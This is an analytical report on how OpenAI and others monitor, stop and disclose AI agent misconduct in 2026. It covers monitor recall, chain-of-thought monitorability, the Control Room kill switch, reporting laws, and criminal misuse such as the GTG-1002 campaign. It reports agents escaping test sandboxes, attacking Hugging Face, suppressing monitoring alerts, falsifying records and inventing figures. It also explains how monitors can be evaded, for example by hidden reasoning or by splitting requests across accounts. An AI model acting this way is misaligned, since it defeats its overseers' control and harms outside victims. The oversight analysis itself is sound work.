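An audit examines a random sample of real activity, including activity the monitor did not flag, more thoroughly than the monitor does. It is the only one of these tests that measures recall on misconduct that actually occurs. Serious misconduct is rare, however, so a random sample may contain few or no cases of it.

Suppose a monitor has correctly flagged 80 violations in a million stretches of work, and auditors find no violations in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged stretches. When a random sample of n items contains no violations, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n. The monitor could therefore have missed up to about 300 violations, so its recall could be anywhere from about 21% (80/380) to 100%. The auditors would need to find no violations in a random sample of about 150,000 unflagged stretches to show that the monitor had missed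 no more than about 20.

Auditors can find more violations per hour of reading if they sample more heavily from activity that the monitor nearly flagged, or from workloads with wide access. They then need to correct for the uneven sampling, and they learn less about misconduct that the monitor did not come close to flagging.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the company's methods. According to Diario TI, it gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's monitors are improving or compare them with anyone else's.

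An audit also needs something that can recognise violations. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI for this. The investigators had about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board and had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the auditing model misses the same violations as the monitor, an audit that finds no missed violations will make the monitor's recall look better than it is.

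### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor watches at all, and recall here refers only to misconduct within that activity. If misconduct is equally common in watched and unwatched activity, then

share of all misconduct caught = coverage × recall

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's code, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found weaknesses in the monitoring in place up to 21 July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates of how much traffic was eligible for monitoring. The share was roughly 75–94% for internal agents that used OpenAI's general programming interface and ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and 99.2% for internal Codex traffic.

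Nobody has published the monitor's recall on this traffic. If recall was 80%, a figure chosen for illustration, and the monitor read everything eligible, it would have caught 60–75% of the misconduct by agents using the general interface and 79% of the misconduct in Codex. These figures apply to the period before OpenAI extended its monitoring.

The calculation is too optimistic if misconduct is concentrated in unmonitored activity. Suppose coverage is 95% and recall is 80%, but half of all misconduct happens in the unmonitored 5%. The monitor then catches 40% of the misconduct, rather than the 76% the calculation gives. Coverage was zero for the hacking evaluations behind the July breach, so better recall would not have helped.

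Limited context can also lower a monitor's recall without changing its coverage. For example, OpenAI monitors some customers' agents but honours agreements not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

### The need for readable reasoning

High recall on past incidents partly reflects how much the agents wrote down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs. But monitors can't rely on readable reasoning indefinitely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, calls it a "fragile opportunity" for safety.

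OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitorability by multiplying a monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

The score is useful for comparing models but less useful for deciding whether a monitor is practical. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81. One with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate scores slightly lower, at 0.80, but raises a hundredth as many false alarms. When misconduct is rare, most security teams would prefer the second monitor.

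Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can now run many of the same tests. They can't run them on OpenAI's unreleased models, which include the model that drove the July attack.

### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), the model's architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data produced by other models. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

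The researchers did not measure directly how often monitors would miss real misconduct. They used two proxies:

- No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that needs to write down the steps of an attack leaves evidence for a monitor, while one that can work them out internally may not.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. A model with more control might be able to leave out a plan or disguise it.

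Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The finding about pretraining is the most troubling because better prediction also makes models more useful. A developer could avoid a particular architecture, but it is unlikely to give up better pretraining. It could use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, which Inc. Russia says is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a stronger model with shorter reasoning. But longer reasoning takes more computing power and time, and a company serving millions of requests has a strong incentive to save both.

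The evidence is limited because both proxies measure what a model could do rather than what it does. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The conclusion about future models is also an extrapolation, and a new training method could change the trend in either direction.

The results are less encouraging than those OpenAI published in March. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that in the open-weight models it examined, control fell as later training increased. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they looked at different models and "later training" covers many methods. But the March result no longer supports a general expectation that more training will keep reasoning readable.

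According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until monitoring reaches a specified milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. He thinks pretraining could start advancing rapidly as soon as 2027.

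Perplexity is worth tracking because it is linked to what models can do without written reasoning. It would not be enough alone, because two models with the same perplexity but different architectures could differ in how much of their thinking a monitor can read.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Astra already does worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. According to its system card, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, its reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. This is more direct evidence than the proxies in the November study, because the tests compare the reasoning with known misconduct.

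The essay argues that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, that within a year this method will very likely be unable to do what OpenAI needs, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. The first prediction fits the November findings. The claim about a backup seems too strong, since the system OpenAI described in October also uses activation probes and network logs. But less informative reasoning would lower recall in the workloads that bypass the probes, where the first check is a model reading text.

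### Why not train on what the monitor flags?

OpenAI doesn't penalise models in training for what its monitors flag, because the models could learn to hide the evidence. Penalties would also make the monitor's results much harder to interpret.

Suppose 10 runs in every 1,000 contain misconduct and the monitor flags eight of them. After training that penalises flagged runs, it flags two per 1,000. Misconduct may have fallen to 2.5 runs per 1,000 with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or it may have stayed at 10 with the monitor now catching only 20%. The developer couldn't tell which from the number of flags, and would need a separate test that wasn't used in training.

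OpenAI has accidentally graded models' reasoning during RL at least once, and it concluded after investigating that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A limited accident may therefore do little harm, but the incident is weak evidence about the effects of deliberately training on a monitor's flags for a whole run.

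### Independent assessments

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and will be able to talk to staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | Main question | Scope and publication |
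|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | What misconduct occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed? | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
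| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal about problems during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of known attempts is weak evidence if monitors can't detect subversive reasoning.

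METR could provide the best evidence on recall because it will independently search for misconduct in records that OpenAI's monitors have already processed. However, the result will apply to only one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the survey METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the monitors, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

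Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Apollo's account of the terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

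Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The assessors are on short pilots, cannot read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nathan Calvin, another critic, calls METR's task extremely narrow but considers the agreements a reasonable first step.

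Three former OpenAI safety researchers object more strongly, saying the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over access at all when Altman had already promised it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, but they also know from the inside how such collaborations work. Mowshowitz worries that their firing will discourage other employees from speaking openly.

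The rule on employees' statements is the most serious restriction. An assessor can see from logs what a monitor flagged, but often only staff can explain why nobody acted on it. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but disclosing one would still leave readers without the explanation.

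## From alert to shutdown and disclosure

When a model in training at OpenAI got onto the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". OpenAI lacked a reliable way to stop the run and took too long to decide whether to stop it.

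### Who decides, and how fast

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

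This rule makes a pause the default when responders are unsure. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let a run continue after a genuine alert. The rule also settles disagreements in which the security team sees an attack and the researchers see a normal part of the test. The run should pause because the teams have not conclusively ruled out an attack.

| Step | OpenAI's rule or limit | Run of 20 September |
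|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Within 30 minutes (target) | Within 15 minutes |
| Begin human review | Page three teams at any hour | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Rule out a false alarm or pause | Within 30 minutes | Shut down after about 2.5 hours |
| Cut off the model's output | Within 35 seconds, since November | By hand |

The September run was an early test of the rule, and the response took far longer than 30 minutes. Even if every step meets its time limit, an agent could continue for about an hour after the system detects it. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to spread, but too slow to prevent the June takeover of the package store.

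The deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, so whether it applies depends on how staff or software rate an alert. In its technical report, OpenAI describes plans for a list of behaviours that must trigger a response, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The second would cover the message board of 27 June. A list of specific behaviours is safer than a general instruction to escalate anything serious, because such an instruction would have left the decision in June to the same people's judgement.

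Responders can end an experiment before the 30 minutes are up, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. According to The Indian Express, the company's September guidelines go further and propose an alert that pages a person and automatically pauses the run. It is better to pause before deliberating when the agent may be about to do something irreversible.

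OpenAI's technical report doesn't yet name who will make the main decisions, including stopping and restarting runs, isolating systems and notifying other organisations. The person who approves a restart should ideally not be the one whose project is waiting for it.

### When weak evidence justifies a stop

A false alarm can waste expensive computing time, but ignoring a real alert can let an intrusion spread. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, S the cost of a needless stop, and H the extra harm if a real intrusion continues. Stopping has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)S, or

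p > S / (S + H)

Suppose a needless stop costs $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and letting a real intrusion continue causes $10 million of extra harm. Stopping is the better choice whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real.

In the earlier example of layered monitoring, 0.19% of the probes' alerts were real, compared with 15% of those left after the reviewing model's check and 89% of those left after the investigating agent's. A developer with these costs should stop a run if an alert remains after the reviewing model's check, even though most such alerts are false, but not because of a probe alone.

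The answer changes if the developer ignores harm to others. Suppose the developer bears only $500,000 of the $10 million loss and other companies bear the rest. A developer that counted only its own losses would want a 17% chance before stopping, so it would let the run continue despite the reviewer's alerts. This is a good reason to set the rule before an alert arrives, and to make developers pay for damage their agents do to others.

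Staff can investigate an alert just as well while the run is paused, and half an hour may be enough to show whether it is real. Training runs regularly save their progress, so a short pause usually loses little more than the time spent idle. Frequent false alarms would still make a strict rule harder to sustain.

### The Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced the Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to models. A job includes its ID with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with the Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system ends the job, the engine refuses its requests.

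Raj reports that OpenAI put this check in the inference engine because its research programs are scattered across the company and change often, while the engine has fewer, more uniform code paths. With the check in the engine, a stop doesn't depend on the research program carrying out a shutdown instruction.

The engine can take up to 35 seconds to act on a stop because it relies on stored authorisations to handle the volume of requests. An agent producing 100 tokens a second could write 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for several commands. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, but faster decisions would help more, because the 30 minutes allowed for deliberation are about 50 times as long. In some cases no person has to decide. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, explains that a monitoring model monitors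 the training of every frontier model and can trigger the Control Room to stop it.

If the Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, a design known as failing closed. This prevents an agent from freeing itself by crashing the service, but a fault or an attack could halt research. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection already covered research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which the Control Room could not stop.

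CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has ended jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The outside assessments OpenAI arranged in November may provide some of this information, since ITPro reports that Apollo Research will have access to records of interventions.

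### What a shutdown leaves behind

CIOL notes that the research program calling the model may keep running after the Control Room cuts off the model's output. Anything the agent has started on another machine may also keep running. After the July attack on OpenAI's systems, responders ended six groups of programs that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding an entire cluster of computers.

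Stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for the package store that were valid for a year. The key that agents stole on 13 July still worked for others six days later, so shutting down those agents would not have been enough to stop its use.

An agent can also leave behind something that does harm only later. On 9 July one workload began replacing a trusted software image in the package store's cache with its own version. Any job that later requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The problem is worse outside the developer's network, because the developer can't remove a malicious package from other people's computers.

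A shutdown can be incomplete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models behind the breach. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. The Control Room should make it easier to find what a shutdown missed, but responders still have to work out which jobs to end. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were spread over several evaluation runs, so ending one job would not have stopped the others. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent, job or task.

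### Keeping evidence and warning others

Responders want to wipe compromised machines quickly, but doing so can destroy evidence. In one case, OpenAI saved copies of the agents' files before removing them from an outside account, and those copies led it to the Hugging Face connection. It also kept the involved models in restricted storage. Investigators need both the records and the model to replay a decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

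Affected organisations need the first warning, because only they can revoke their credentials and search their own systems. That warning can be brief and provisional. The makers of any software with a newly discovered flaw should hear next. In July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the package store, about the first flaw within a day of taking the store offline. An outside tester running the evaluation should also tell the model's developer at once, since the same model may be running elsewhere.

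Lawyers and regulators may want the records too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena.

### Safety cases and the decision to restart

OpenAI had restarted a paused system under new conditions before it discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures its tests had missed. It restored limited access only after it had turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs, and given users more control. These changes are a more convincing basis for a restart than the repair of the package store in July, because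 they addressed the model's behaviour as well as the escape route.

A safety case is a more formal version of the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

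The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misconduct. They call for developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set thresholds that would block further training. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to models that staff or customers are already using.

By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company can enforce this through the Control Room, because a job must register before it can get any output. It is less clear how demanding these safety cases are. Only six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described rigorous safety cases as a distant goal, so the approved documents may be closer to the basic documentation it wanted in the meantime.

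A safety case for training also goes out of date as the model improves. Suppose the case rests on a test in which OpenAI's strongest model failed to escape from the sandbox. That is good evidence at the start of a run, but the model in training may become better at escaping than the model used in the test. The case should therefore state when to repeat the test and what result would stop the run. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by recommending that saved versions of the model in training attack the sandbox.

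OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, may review the company's decisions to move a model to its next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. OpenAI lists safety cases among the requirements that have slowed its releases, which suggests they are more than a formality. But outsiders can't judge an individual safety case unless OpenAI publishes it or shows it to an assessor.

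### How the training pauses ended

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each type of job separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened the research environment and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards first.

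The escape of 20 September happened twenty-three days later. The August checks had evidently missed the misconfiguration that made it possible. OpenAI responded with a second pause, covering training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models.

Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, according to The Insider. Three weeks later, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new offline environment and the attacks OpenAI ordered on it. Those attacks were a better test than waiting for a training run to go wrong. But the two pauses had the same weakness as the decision to restart cyber evaluations on 7 July, because OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them.

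OpenAI lost research time during the pauses, and a competitor could have used that time to catch up. An industry-wide rule would reduce this disadvantage and make it harder for a company to lower its standard for restarting when a rival is about to release a model.

### What the law requires developers to report

The main reporting laws have different triggers and deadlines, and none of them clearly covers an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

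| Law | Report to | Deadline | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Generally not covered before release |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Covered, but few incidents qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably similar to California |

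The EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The deadline comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, whereas an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so the law might cover that part of the incident. But the agents were running a test version with reduced safeguards, so whether the law applies is open to dispute.

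California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model can qualify without being released. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the Californian and EU laws, so it covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight.

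The law's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. Under the version California enacted in 2025, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, but some agents did practise falsifying their records, which OpenAI might have had to report. A company could plausibly argue, though, that such small experiments fell short of the threshold.

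New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline will be more useful to other potential victims, since agents moved through Hugging Face's systems in under three days.

The serious delay in the Hugging Face breach came before OpenAI recognised its own role, so shorter reporting deadlines would not have revealed the breach much sooner. A law could address this by requiring reports of specific events, such as any unauthorised connection from a closed test to an outside system, whether or not it caused harm. Such a rule would produce many minor reports, but it would also have given regulators a chance to learn about the problem in May.

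Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. These records would help defenders and outside researchers, but they could also reveal unpatched flaws, stolen data and working methods of attack. Giving them to a regulator first, and publishing an edited version once the victims have fixed their systems, would keep much of the benefit.

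### What OpenAI discloses voluntarily

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misconduct by its models, along with six examples. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A published report describes what happened, any harm it caused and how the company discovered it.

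In one example, a model used exposed access keys without permission to look for earnings figures, then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. OpenAI also counted 27 cases in which an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work. The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, and the public learned of it about eleven months later.

The framework followed a dispute about an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software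 repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. Written criteria should make such omissions harder to justify, but a voluntary framework still lets the company decide which incidents meet them.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. The state therefore doesn't have to show that the breach met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

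Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks, though the complaint does describe other intrusions, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The total shows that the problem recurred, but judging how serious it usually was would require the number of test runs and a definition of losing control.

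The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court-ordered changes and the loss of profits could matter far more. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

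In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and disclosure framework. The incidents at Anthropic support his point about the wider industry, but they don't rebut the more specific complaint that OpenAI continued testing after its own staff had seen agents reach the internet. The state's case looks strong on that point, although the agents' earlier internet access did not make an attack on this scale certain.

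The complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This could discourage other developers from looking for misconduct or writing about it, because a company that keeps few records and searches none of them would have less to hand over. Courts and lawmakers could counter that incentive by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly and penalising those that conceal what they find or fail to keep records.

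## Detecting customers and criminals who misuse models

The monitors described so far look for agents that exceed their instructions. When a criminal uses a model, the agent may be following its instructions exactly, but the person giving them has no right to attack the target. The provider, the company that runs the model for customers, has to infer this from the requests and the account's history and links to other accounts.

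### Filters on requests and outputs

A cyber classifier that checks only requests can miss a malicious request whose wording hides its purpose. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as students and researchers to get around its safeguards. Checking the output as well can catch such requests, because attack code looks much the same whatever reason the customer gave for wanting it.

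Anthropic reports that the safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuse 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day for a provider handling 10 million daily requests. But those safeguards mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, which few customers ask about in dangerous detail. Many people do security work for a living, so a cyber classifier must handle far more legitimate requests that resemble attacks. GPT-5.5's default protections, which made it fail every exploit task in Wang and colleagues' tests, would also block a researcher who builds exploits to assess how serious a flaw is.

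### Patterns across accounts

An attacker can divide an intrusion into requests that each look harmless, so providers also look at an account's whole history. Suppose a sensitive classifier flags 1% of a security professional's requests and 5% of an attacker's. One flag is weak evidence, but over 200 requests the professional would average two flags and the attacker ten. If the provider reviews every account with at least eight flags, it will catch about 79% of such attackers and also select about 0.1% of professionals. These figures assume that flags are independent, but a professional could trigger many during one unusual project.

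An attacker can largely defeat this rule by spreading the 200 requests evenly over four accounts, which leaves only about a 1% chance that any of them reaches eight flags. To catch this attacker, the provider has to recognise that the accounts are connected, for instance because they share payment details, network addresses or nearly identical instructions to an agent. But colleagues at a security company may also share all three, so a match does not prove misuse.

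If 100,000 professionals and ten attackers each had one account, the rule would flag about 100 professionals and eight attackers, so a person should review a flagged account before the provider bans it.

Other companies may have evidence that the provider lacks. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that Google found a server that organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. With such a list, each provider could revoke its stolen keys and check how the thieves had used them. A tip about an attacker's methods is less precise, but a provider can still use it to search its own records.

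### Vetted access for defenders

In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that security researchers and the company Huntress had built working exploits within a day of disclosure. According to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, researchers did this with AI, and four days later an attacker who had probably also used AI struck hundreds of organisations. Defenders build exploits to check whether a patch works or to learn what an attack looks like in their logs. A classifier that is given only the request and the resulting code has little basis for distinguishing defenders from attackers.

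Vetted-access programmes check the customer as well as the request. The provider establishes who an applicant is and why they need the capability, then relaxes the filters for that account. Google's Fairwind Program gives verified defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities.

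Vetting reduces false alarms for the people it admits. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may find it harder to qualify than the staff of a large security company, even though many organisations depend on their code. Vetting also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief, and it can't establish that an approved customer has permission to attack a particular target. The provider still has to monitor vetted accounts for sudden changes in location, volume or targets, rather than for security work as such.

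### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic says that it detected the operation on its own in mid-September. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one may have alerted the attackers, but leaving the accounts open would have let the intrusions continue.

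*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the attackers built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. They also split the attack into separate tasks and used false personas, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. This got them past the safeguards on individual requests. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. It also wrote reports that other operators could use to continue the work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*.

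Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. If people do a share h of the work, the same team can in principle handle 1/h times as much, which here means five to ten times. But Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check them. If checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time needed to do it, the gain falls to

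1 / (h + c(1 − h))

If c is one tenth, the team could handle about 3.6 to 5.3 times as much work. Unreliable results could therefore have reduced the attackers' benefit from automation by up to half without making the campaign pointless.

Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the coordination and volume of the attacks were new. The estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the work also depends on how one measures work, since choosing a target takes little time but matters more than a thousand scans. A handful of successes among 30 targets doesn't show whether the model made the group more successful or only let it attempt more attacks. These are reasons to doubt how much the model contributed, but not that the campaign took place.

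Anthropic's misuse report of 1 September 2026 provides more recent evidence than the campaign. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and reports about it, lists 37 labels for groups or operations under the report. According to Anthropic, people still chose the targets at that point.

### From "not yet observed" to exploit_agent

Google publishes regular reports on attackers' use of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) covers the May edition, which described the first confirmed case of criminals doing this. They had planned a mass attack, but their own mistakes probably interfered with it. SOFX reports that Google did not believe they had used its Gemini model. If they had not, monitoring Gemini accounts would not have revealed them.

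Google Threat Intelligence Group published the next edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September. Help Net Security reports that Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but it had seen substantial automation. One attacker, probably after money, broke into a company's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot and written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose.

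In the edition of 16 November, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. The evidence was a framework called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw that the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it.

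NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that such flaws are not zero-days, because a fix already exists. They endanger sites that haven't installed it. According to NTN24, Google says models do well at this because the attacker can concentrate on a limited set of material, such as the two versions of the code and the release notes. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much wider search.

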